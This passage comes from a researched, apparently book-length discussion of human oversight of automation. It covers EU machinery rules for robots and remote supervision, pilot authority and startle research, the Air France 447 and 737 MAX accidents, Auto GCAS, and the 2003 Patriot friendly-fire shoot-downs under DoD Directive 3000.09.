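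The method works only if the sensors detect the person. The Machinery Regulation requires a protective device to stop the machine, or keep it from starting, if one of the device's components fails. This rule covers a scanner that fails, but not a pallet that hides someone from a working scanner, so the designer has to look for blind spots before the robot goes into service.

The second method accepts that the robot may touch someone and limits the force and pressure of the contact. Some simple physics shows why a person can't do this job with a button. Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 8 kg bumps into a part of the body that gives way like a spring with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If the motor doesn't push any further:

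**peak force = speed × √(mass × stiffness)**

**time to peak = (π ÷ 2) × √(mass ÷ stiffness)**

At 1 metre per second, the contact force peaks at about 447 newtons, and at 0.25 metres per second at about 112 newtons. Both peaks come 0.03 seconds after the first touch. Nobody can press a button in that time, and even the robot's own sensors may barely react before the force peaks, so the designer has to limit the force beforehand by making the arm slow, light or soft enough.

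Force limits protect people from the robot's arm much better than from what it is holding. A robot that moves gently enough to bump a shoulder without harm could still cause a serious injury if it held a knife. The calculation also leaves out people trapped between the arm and a wall, where the motor may keep pushing. A quick stop isn't enough for them, because someone still has to free them from an arm whose brakes may have locked. ISO 13850 requires that an emergency stop not interfere with functions that release trapped people.

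### Supervising a mobile machine from a distance

The Machinery Regulation also covers *autonomous mobile machinery*, such as a driverless tractor or a warehouse vehicle that works without constant attention from an operator. Where relevant, a human supervisor must be able to watch the machine remotely. The supervisory function may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it or send it to a safe position. If this function is switched off, the machine must not be able to operate.

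The Regulation describes the supervisor's surveillance as "non permanent", so she doesn't have to watch all the time. It requires the machine to alert her to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need her to intervene. Her role is closer to that of a driver in a Level 3 car than in a Level 2 car, and it is just as vulnerable to failures that trigger no alert.

The time test shows that an alert may come too late to prevent an accident. Suppose a driverless tractor is travelling at 10 km/h when it sends an alert. The supervisor takes 5 seconds to find the right camera picture, understand it and press stop, and the network adds half a second. The tractor travels another 15 metres before it starts to brake. The supervisor could still stop it before it reached a blocked path 50 metres ahead, but not before it hit a child who had just stepped out from behind a hedge just in front of it.

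Under the Regulation, the supervisor is only a backup for protecting that child, like a worker who can press the red button in a factory. The machine must either work inside an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, and it must do both if the risk assessment requires it. Its control system must also perform the safety functions by itself, even while it is carrying out the supervisor's orders.

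The supervisor may use her remote controls only when she can see the machine's movements and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. This restriction makes sense for starting the machine, but read literally, it also forbids her to stop the machine remotely when mud covers a camera or a sensor has failed, which is when she may most want to. A sensible manufacturer would make the machine stop by itself in these cases, and then the rule would probably do little harm.

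Machines that a person drives by remote control have a stricter default. They must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if the system detects a fault in a safety-related part or if a confirming signal doesn't arrive within a set time. The manufacturer has to choose that time carefully, because a machine moving at 10 km/h travels nearly 3 metres during a one-second wait.

### Moving the AI rules into machinery law

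A machine containing AI could have come under the safety rules of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment that also postponed Article 14, settles this overlap in favour of machinery law. The Commission must write the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe.

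The change may affect few machines at first. The UK has to follow it in Northern Ireland, and the *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade sets out two conditions for a high-risk machine. The AI must serve as a safety component, and the machine must belong to a class that in principle needs an outside safety assessment. The Department expects relatively few current products to meet both. A vision system that detects people near a press could qualify, but software that only makes the press run more efficiently would not.

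The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states in its preamble that the provider determines whether a system is intended to have a safety function. However, AI also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, so a manufacturer couldn't avoid the rules just by describing a people-detecting camera as a tool for improving workflow.

Between January 2027 and August 2028, machines with software that changes its behaviour must already meet the Machinery Regulation's own requirements. Such a machine may not act outside its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it "at all times" to keep it safe. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply, but most of these, including the one on human oversight, aren't finished. According to EUROGIP, the Machinery Regulation still had no AI standards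 of its own in August 2026.

The Commission has some freedom in how it carries over the AI Act's requirements. The Department notes that the Commission may not need to repeat a requirement if the Machinery Regulation already deals with the same risk. The Commission could easily leave out the stop button in Article 14 for this reason, since machines must already have an emergency stop and the existing rules for it are more exact. The parts of Article 14 about understanding a system and resisting automation bias would add more. A worker can press a red button without knowing how the machine works, but a remote supervisor with a camera picture and an alert has to judge whether the machine has correctly identified what is in front of it.

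## Final authority in the cockpit, startle and surprise

A factory worker can stop a machine and walk away, but a pilot who switches off an automated system still has to fly the plane. Aviation law therefore gives the captain much broader authority than a right to stop a machine, and airlines train her for years to use it. If any supervisor can take over from automation at short notice, an airline pilot should be able to.

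### What the pilot in command may do

Every flight has a *pilot in command*, the person legally in charge of the aircraft. The US rule, 14 CFR 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes her directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and the "final authority" on it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, she may break any of the general flight rules in the same part of the Code of Federal Regulations, as far as needed to deal with the emergency. She doesn't need permission, though the regulator may ask for a written report afterwards.

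The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets a similar rule for the rest of the world in Annex 2 to the treaty on civil aviation. The annex, as quoted in imibo's *Pilot in command (PIC)*, makes the pilot in command responsible even when somebody else is at the controls. The pilot may depart from the rules when safety makes it absolutely necessary, and has "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) repeats those words for the EU. In the US, a separate rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) also gives an airline captain full authority, "without limitation", over the rest of the crew.

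These rules clearly give the captain final authority and let her use it on her own judgement. But they mostly settle disputes between people, for example when a captain rejects an air traffic controller's instruction. Rule 91.3 doesn't require a manufacturer to build an aircraft that she can always overrule. Separate certification rules cover controls such as the button that disconnects the autopilot. Final authority also doesn't guarantee her any particular amount of time to use it.

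### A bang and a mismatch

Startle and surprise can both delay a pilot in an emergency. A 2018 review for EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, distinguishes between them because people in aviation often use the words interchangeably.

*Startle* is a reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus, such as a loud bang. The pilot blinks, her muscles tense and her heart speeds up. The reflex lasts no more than about 1.5 seconds, but it interrupts simple tasks for up to 3 seconds and complex manual tasks for up to 10. Martin, Murray and Bates (2013), in *Pathological Reactions*, cite experiments in which a severe startle impaired people's thinking and dexterity for up to 30 seconds.

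*Surprise* is a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens. Even silence can surprise a pilot who expected an alert. Surprise usually lasts longer than startle because she has to revise her picture of the situation before she can choose what to do. In the time test, startle mainly interrupts acting, while surprise lengthens the time she needs to understand the situation. Surprise can also mislead her, because people tend to concentrate on the most noticeable information, which may not be the most important.

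In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effects of startle and surprise separately. In a simulated light aircraft, 26 professional pilots flew eight short flights, most of which included a problem such as an engine failure or a lightning strike. As they flew, they heard a series of numbers and clicked a button once for each odd number and twice for each even number.

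Each extra point on a five-point startle scale slowed pilots' answers by 49 milliseconds, so moving from the bottom of the scale to the top would add only about a fifth of a second. Surprise had no significant effect of its own. The lightning strike was the most startling event, yet pilots answered about as fast as during a normal take-off. After the engine failure, when they had to keep the aircraft straight by hand, they answered nearly half a second slower than their baseline and got many more answers wrong.

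The number task measured the pilots' spare attention, not how long they took to deal with the emergency. Still, the result suggests the bang often matters less than the problem that comes with it. Chen and colleagues think their surprising events may have been too simple to require much rethinking.

### The same emergency, presented differently

Airline pilots regularly rehearse emergencies, and this prepares them well for emergencies that resemble the rehearsals. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 responded correctly when emergencies were presented as they had been in training. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar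 ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) measured the delay in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They tested recovery from a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. Twenty airline pilots had a briefing and practised recovering from several stalls. Each then faced the same new stall twice, once with a warning that it would happen at a landmark and once without.

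For the second kind, the researchers told the pilots they were starting a different experiment about illusions of movement. Just before the landmark, they asked each pilot to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, so that he looked away from the instruments. Then a strong simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

| | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---:|---:|
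| Average time to first response | 2.02 s | 4.12 s |
| Gave priority to lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose promptly and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average height lost | 1,508 ft | 1,693 ft |

Surprise doubled the average response time. If the times followed a log-normal distribution, as drivers' takeover times roughly do, the 95th percentile rose from about 3.8 to 6.1 seconds. Some of the delay must come from looking away rather than from surprise, but looking away is a less convincing explanation for why so many pilots did things in the wrong order once they had started.

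All 20 pilots recovered safely both times, but they had practised stalls only minutes earlier. A pilot on a real flight may not have practised one for years.

Martin and colleagues tested how startle affected 18 pilots in an airline's simulator. The pilots were descending through cloud towards a runway, and the startling event came 40 feet above the height at which they had to see the runway or abandon the landing. The cloud extended 100 feet below that height, so they should all have climbed away. Five pilots performed normally and six were slightly delayed. The other seven did very poorly, either reacting impulsively or delaying significantly. Three pilots descended to less than 100 feet above the ground, and two landed after a badly unstable approach.

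It seems a little harsh to count the pilots who climbed away immediately among the seven, because they would have had to do so 40 feet later anyway. The three who kept descending are stronger evidence, because they had rehearsed this decision many times and only had to stop descending.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the two co-pilots had to fly by hand while the captain was resting outside the cockpit. They stalled the aircraft and it fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The table is based on the final report of BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

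| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---:|---|
| 0 s | One co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 s | The other says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left-hand display shows the correct speed again |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins |
| About 97 s | The captain returns; the warning stops within seconds, after sounding for 54 s |
| About 2 min | The aircraft is falling through 31,500 ft, deeply stalled |
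| 4 min 23 s | The recording ends |

Designers had expected a crew to react to a stall warning within a few seconds, but neither co-pilot ever mentioned the warning. BEA concluded that by about two minutes, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation well might have recovered. The crew therefore had roughly a minute between the start of the continuous warning and the point where recovery became doubtful, ten times as long as a slow pilot needed in Landman and colleagues' surprise stall. By those figures, they had time to save the aircraft but failed to because they never worked out what was wrong.

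BEA gives several likely reasons. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have masked the stall warning. The stall warning had also sounded twice, very briefly, just after the autopilot disconnected, which may have made it less believable. Crews in earlier incidents had tended to treat such warnings as false. The displays had no separate visual signal for a stall, and guidance bars that reappeared on the screen indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. He may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. He may also have believed it couldn't stall, because its computers normally prevent this, but they had turned off that protection when they lost reliable speed readings.

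The warning then became misleading. It stopped when the measured speeds fell so low that the computers rejected them as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was correct, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. By then it was probably too late to recover, but a pilot trying to learn from the aircraft's response would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

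It was also unclear who was in charge. The captain had left without formally naming which co-pilot would stand in for him. When the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced co-pilot quickly took the lead, although the other was flying. About a minute and a half later, the more experienced co-pilot took the controls without saying so, and his colleague took them back almost at once. The captain returned a few seconds later with the authority to settle the matter, but he had missed the beginning and his colleagues couldn't explain it. He needed time to understand the situation, as even drivers who look up from a phone on an ordinary motorway need several seconds to take in the traffic.

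Giving one person final authority can cause problems if that person freezes. Martin and colleagues interviewed a pilot whose captain had set up a steep descent towards a runway and then stopped responding. The first officer repeatedly tried to warn him, tried to take over and finally hit him, but none of this worked. The captain recovered when they came out of the cloud and saw an apartment building ahead, which he narrowly avoided.

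BEA also criticised the pilots' training. The pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in their basic training and one or two later simulator sessions, and they knew the warning was coming. US and European regulators have since added startle and surprise to training for recovering from stalls and similar upsets. This should help, provided instructors vary the exercises enough to surprise pilots.

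However, airlines can't rehearse everything. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that advanced aircraft can get into too many states for anyone to write a checklist for each. They also expect the remaining surprises to become rarer and stranger as automation improves. Experience may not fully make up for this. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, an emergency slowed the more experienced pilots less. But EASA's review describes an earlier study in which flying expertise did not significantly improve how pilots handled unexpected events, whereas good general judgement did.

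### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor activated it repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, killing 346 people in total.

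The pilots had the right to intervene and a physical control for doing so, a pair of switches beside the throttles that cut power to the motor that moved the tail. Boeing's safety case relied on pilots recognising the problem and countering it within seconds. According to the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, which investigated the crashes, federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

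Those six seconds made a large difference. MCAS moved the tail by about 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time:

**movement after 4 seconds = 0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees**

**time to reach the limit = 2.5 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds**

A pilot who responded in four seconds therefore had less than half as much movement to correct as one who took ten. If she corrected it with the trim switches on her control column but left the motor's power on, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

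The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the moving tail without the other effects of a failed sensor. On the flights that crashed, the same fault also shook the control column to warn of a stall and produced false warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots had to work out which symptoms mattered. Before the first crash, pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS.

Lion Air's captain countered MCAS more than 20 times but never used the cut-off switches. The day before, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. That crew had an extra pilot in the cockpit, who could watch while the other two were busy. At least some crews could therefore use their right to stop MCAS, but four seconds was a poor estimate of how long they would take.

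The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast, with its tail so far out of position, that they couldn't turn the manual wheel to bring the nose back up. They appear to have switched the motor back on for help, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Stopping the software had been enough early on, but now the pilots also had to undo what it had done, and they no longer had the strength or the height to do that.

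The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, let the MAX return to service in November 2020 with changed software. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once per event and can't push harder than the pilot can pull. These changes make a slow response much less dangerous. A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which calls for realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong.

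The word "realistic" doesn't specify a number, but an inspector can cite it to ask for measurements. Useful measurements would come from ordinary airline pilots who don't know what is about to fail, in a simulator that reproduces every alert. Landman and colleagues' results suggest that forewarning the pilots could easily halve the measured response time.

### Acting after the pilot should have

In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which is designed for pilots who don't respond at all. A fighter pilot can black out in a hard turn, or concentrate on a target and fail to notice the ground. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. When only an immediate pull-up will avoid a crash, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override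 it.

A simplified example shows how late such a system can wait:

**height needed = descent rate × response time + height lost in the pull-up**

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 200 metres per second at an angle of 30 degrees, losing 100 metres of height every second. If it pulls up with a net acceleration of 40 m/s², it follows a curve with a radius of 200² ÷ 40, or 1,000 metres, and loses another 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 134 metres, before it is level. The table includes an assumed one second for the aircraft to roll level and start pulling up. For the pilots, it also includes the average response times from the stall experiment, which are only a rough guide to a different emergency.

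| Who starts the pull-up | Response time, including the aircraft's | Height needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Automatic system | 1.0 s | 234 m |
| Pilot who expects to act | 3.0 s | 434 m |
| Surprised pilot | 5.1 s | 644 m |

Auto GCAS can wait to intervene until the aircraft is a little more than 234 metres above the ground. A pilot flying low deliberately would normally have pulled up by then, so the system rarely interferes. In 2016, a student pilot blacked out over Arizona and his aircraft went into a dive while his instructor, in another aircraft, called on him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

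The override gives the pilot little real control over when the system acts, because the manoeuvre lasts only seconds. This is acceptable because a mistaken pull-up usually takes the aircraft away from the ground, whereas MCAS pushed an airliner towards the ground when it activated by mistake. Auto GCAS still depends on accurate maps and a correct position, and an airliner full of passengers couldn't make the same violent manoeuvre. Airliners mostly have a spoken "pull up" warning instead, which leaves the crew to act. This warning sounded on two of the approaches in Martin and colleagues' experiment.

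### When the crew has minutes

Defenders of final authority can cite flights that pilots saved because they were free to improvise. On 15 January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 at about 2,800 feet, shortly after it left LaGuardia Airport in New York. Controllers offered Captain Chesley Sullenberger runways at two airports. He judged that he couldn't reach either and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike. All 155 people on board survived.

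The NTSB later had pilots try to reach an airport in a simulator. They knew what would happen and turned back immediately, and they landed successfully in 8 of 15 usable attempts. To allow for the time a real crew would need to recognise the problem and decide, the pilot in another attempt waited 35 seconds before turning back, and he didn't reach the runway. One delayed attempt isn't enough to establish exactly when it became too late to return, but the immediate turns were an unfair standard for someone who had just lost both engines without warning.

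The emergency therefore had two last useful moments. The one for returning to LaGuardia probably passed while the crew were still working out what they could do, but the one for landing on the river came minutes later. Sullenberger's authority was valuable because it let him give up the first option in time to carry out the second. The crew completed only about a third of their checklist for losing both engines, which assumed a much greater height. The Airbus's automation also helped by limiting how far he could raise the nose just before touchdown, which guarded against a stall.

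A crew with more time can rely less on quick judgement. When an engine burst on Qantas Flight 32 in 2010, the pilots kept their damaged Airbus A380 in the air and spent about 50 minutes working through the alerts before preparing to land. All 469 people on board survived.

It is hard to say how often pilots rescue flights in this way, because many successful rescues look like uneventful landings. EASA's review cites a study of reported surprises in which the unexpected event made matters worse in 72 per cent of accidents and in 71 per cent of flights that ended normally, so pilots evidently recover from many surprises.

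Pilots can also fail to save an aircraft when they have minutes to act. Sullenberger knew within seconds of hitting the birds that he had lost both engines. The crew of Air France 447 had almost a minute longer after their autopilot disconnected than he had after the bird strike, but they never recognised that their aircraft had stalled.

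## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 and the time to veto a launch

If the crew of an automated missile battery have set it to fire unless they object, they can destroy an aircraft by doing nothing. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, although people had the authority to hold fire both times.

### How a Patriot battery engaged a target

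Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects an object, and its software classifies the object by characteristics such as its flight path and whether it answers an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The crew see the classification as a symbol on a screen. They are supposed to add information the software lacks, such as where friendly aircraft are flying.

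*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two ways of operating the system. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the launch, while in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, so the time to veto continues after launch. For example, if the system fires 20 seconds after classifying a target and the missile flies for another 15, the operator has almost 35 seconds to prevent a mistaken hit.

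John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years and studied the shoot-downs for the Army. He traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works in lower and much busier airspace. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

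That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews had to stop Iraqi Scud missiles. Engaging a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to control each one. Hawley believes the Army came out of the war too confident in the automatic mode. He warned about this in a 1992 paper, but the Army didn't act on it.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at nearly 18,000 feet when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, got no reply and fired. The missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

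The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, which found that the crew had "about one minute to decide whether to engage". The summary doesn't name the operating mode, but it describes the crew deciding to engage and launching the missile, which sounds more like an approval than a missed veto. If so, requiring a human decision did not prevent the shoot-down.

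A minute is much longer than the few seconds that drivers usually get, but the crew had little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could send the encrypted Mode 4 IFF signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its own crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew's check therefore seemed to confirm the software's mistaken identification.

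The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. This case is awkward for the time test because the most useful evidence didn't exist yet, so thinking faster wouldn't have helped the crew understand the situation sooner. They had to be willing to wait for that evidence while a missile appeared to be flying towards them.

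### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the first shoot-down, commanders wanted a "second look" before each launch. According to Hawley, batteries left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system could still select a target, but it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. UPI (2003) reported that he had named avoiding Patriots as one of his main concerns in his last e-mail home. Two Patriot batteries told a command centre that they had detected an Iraqi ballistic missile, but there was no missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars close to each other could create "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft.

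Two matching reports would normally be reassuring. But if interference between the radars caused both, the second report added no independent evidence.

The tactical director, who was in charge of the engagement, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare. He either didn't know or didn't remember that the battery was in automatic mode, so the first available launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. The Patriot missile searched for the ballistic missile with its own seeker, but found White's jet instead and killed him.

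NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes a military summary that makes the order sound more deliberate. In it, the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and ordered the battery to launch status. The two accounts differ on what the director intended, but in both the order led to a launch. The standby procedure was supposed to add a decision, but it used the same command to ready the battery and to fire.

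None of the main accounts gives the time for this decision in seconds. Some simple physics shows roughly how long such a decision can take. Ignoring air resistance, a ballistic missile fired at 45 degrees to a target 150 km away is in flight for:

**flight time = √(2 × range ÷ g) = √(2 × 150,000 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 175 seconds**

Suppose the radar needs 60 seconds to detect and classify the missile, and the interceptor has to launch 50 seconds before impact. That leaves 65 seconds for the battery and the command centre to share. A missile with a quarter of the range would be in flight for half as long, and on the same assumptions there would be no time left.

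An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and attributes it to hindsight bias. The time test partly supports Hawley's view. If the director thought he had only prepared the launchers, he had to notice that one had fired before he could start to question the target.

### What went wrong besides the lack of time

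The two cases had several causes in common, but not in the same proportions.

| Cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong classification** | Very broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles matched a descending aircraft | Interference produced a ballistic missile that didn't exist |
| **Identification signals** | The aircraft's IFF had failed, and the battery lacked the Mode 1 codes | Probably less important, because the track wasn't a real object that could reply |
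| **Isolation** | The crew had only a radio relay and a limited picture of the airspace | The batteries could reach a command centre, but both reported the same false missile |
| **Training** | Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system | Hawley sees the same training and trust behind this launch |
| **Time** | About a minute | Unknown, but no further approval was needed after the "ready" order |

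According to *Machine Failing*, testers had found before the shoot-downs that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in the operators' training. The Register (2004) quotes a reporter who was in a command post during the war when a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" Such a warning isn't much of a safeguard, because it depends on someone with better information happening to be nearby.

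The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The board also criticised the poor sharing of information between air-defence systems and the way Patriot was operated, which was largely automatic and relied on crews trusting the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles to engage among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

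These numbers show why trust was so risky. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about 0.005 per cent. But an operator doesn't need to know how often the system is right about all flights. She needs to know how often it is right when it is about to fire:

**share of engagements against friendly aircraft = 2 ÷ (9 + 2) ≈ 18%**

Almost one in five engagements was therefore a mistake, even though the system left practically every friendly flight alone. This figure excludes false tracks that crews didn't fire at, so the symbols on their screens may have been wrong even more often.

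*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced crews would probably not have made much difference, because they would still have had very little time and information. This seems too pessimistic about the Tornado, because a crew who had practised with false alarms might have been readier to wait, which required no extra information. The argument is more convincing for the F/A-18, where the false track apparently came with a matching report from a second battery. The Army Research Laboratory similarly began by investigating how alert Patriot operators were and ended by warning against putting too much of the blame on them.

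### When silence counts as consent

When an operator has a veto, the system fires unless the operator stops it. Whether firing saves lives or takes them depends on what the target actually is.

| The target is really | Approval required, operator does nothing | Veto available, operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **An enemy missile** | The missile gets through | The system intercepts it |
| **A friendly aircraft** | The aircraft flies on | The system shoots it down |

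Suppose operators have 60 seconds to decide, and half reach a correct decision within 40 seconds and 95 per cent within 90. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, about one in five will decide too late. A system that needs their approval to fire will then fail to engage about one in five enemy missiles, while a system they can only veto will shoot down about one in five of the friendly aircraft it has misclassified.

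An unsure operator has the same problem as a slow one. If the system needs her approval to launch, she can wait until she knows more. If she only has a veto, she has to overrule a machine she has learned to trust before she is certain. If she is still checking when the time to object runs out, the launch goes ahead as if she had approved it.

Long quiet shifts make this worse, as they do for drivers who supervise automation. A general who asked for help after the shoot-downs described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

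Requiring approval for a launch works better than allowing a veto only if the operator is prepared to withhold approval. An operator who approves whatever the software recommends adds a delay and very little judgement. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been trained to fire early and trust the system, which encouraged that kind of approval.

### The case for firing without waiting

Defenders of the automatic mode can point out that a missile which gets through also kills people. In 1991, a Scud killed 28 US soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. A timing error in the software caused the failure, so the case shows the danger of a missed interception but not that human operators are too slow.

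If we count only lives, and assume that the interceptor always works, firing is better than holding fire as long as:

**p × deaths from a mistaken shot < (1 − p) × deaths from the missile**

If a mistaken shot would kill two people and an enemy missile would kill 28, firing leads to fewer deaths on average unless the probability that the target is friendly is above 28 ÷ 30, or 93 per cent. On these figures, a crew that can't find out more in time should fire even at a target that is probably friendly.

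This argument is strong, but the missile that hit Dhahran killed unusually many people. If the average missile would kill only one person, the limit falls to 33 per cent. The formula also compares firing with never firing, when the choice is often between firing now and firing ten seconds later. Waiting may do no harm if the interceptor can still reach the missile.

After the second shoot-down, the Air Force tried the opposite approach and barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its own controllers. Hawley notes that this is often impractical against ballistic missiles because there isn't time to ask, and that it effectively took Patriot out of the war. There were no more Patriot launches, but luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to stop either, so the approval rule was never tested against one.

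Patriot had also done well at its main job. The Defense Science Board counted eight successful interceptions and one probable success against the nine missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Automation matters even more when many missiles arrive together. If 20 arrive within a minute and an operator takes 10 seconds to approve each launch, approving them all takes more than three minutes. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that a high level of automation is clearly necessary against such an attack.

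The argument is weaker for anti-radiation missiles. The British board thought the software's criteria should have reflected the threat from Iraq rather than the many different missiles available worldwide. A sensible compromise would be to allow automatic fire only against ballistic missiles and require approval for everything else. Even this wouldn't have saved White, because the software had put a false track in the ballistic missile category. Somebody would also need to check that category for false tracks.

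### What the Army changed

Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong. The Army added oversight of decisions to fire and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Trainees now learn how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification. *Machine Failing* adds that the military upgraded the software and adjusted the displays.

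The British board also wanted changes on the aircraft's side, and the Royal Air Force commander who reviewed its report recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Such measures help a missile crew without requiring it to act faster. A Tornado crew that knew its IFF had failed could have followed the procedures for returning without it.

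The results were mixed. When Hawley wrote in 2017, the Army hadn't made the training much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still happened when the Army tested new Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from the script and crews met a situation they hadn't practised. The Air Force still controlled permission to fire, which gave crews less freedom to make the same mistake, so it is hard to tell how much they had improved.

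### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on such weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A Patriot battery in automatic mode fits that description well.

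The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment beforehand, by deciding where and when to switch on the automatic mode. Many people mistakenly think the directive requires a person to approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an Army colonel who made this mistake in 2021 about the original version.

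The directive, which *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) reproduces with comments, also covers ending an engagement. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and area that match the operator's intentions, or else end the engagement or request more input. This rule would help with a missile that strays outside its area. It wouldn't have helped the Tornado or White, because in both cases the software's target seemed to be just what the Patriot crew wanted to hit.

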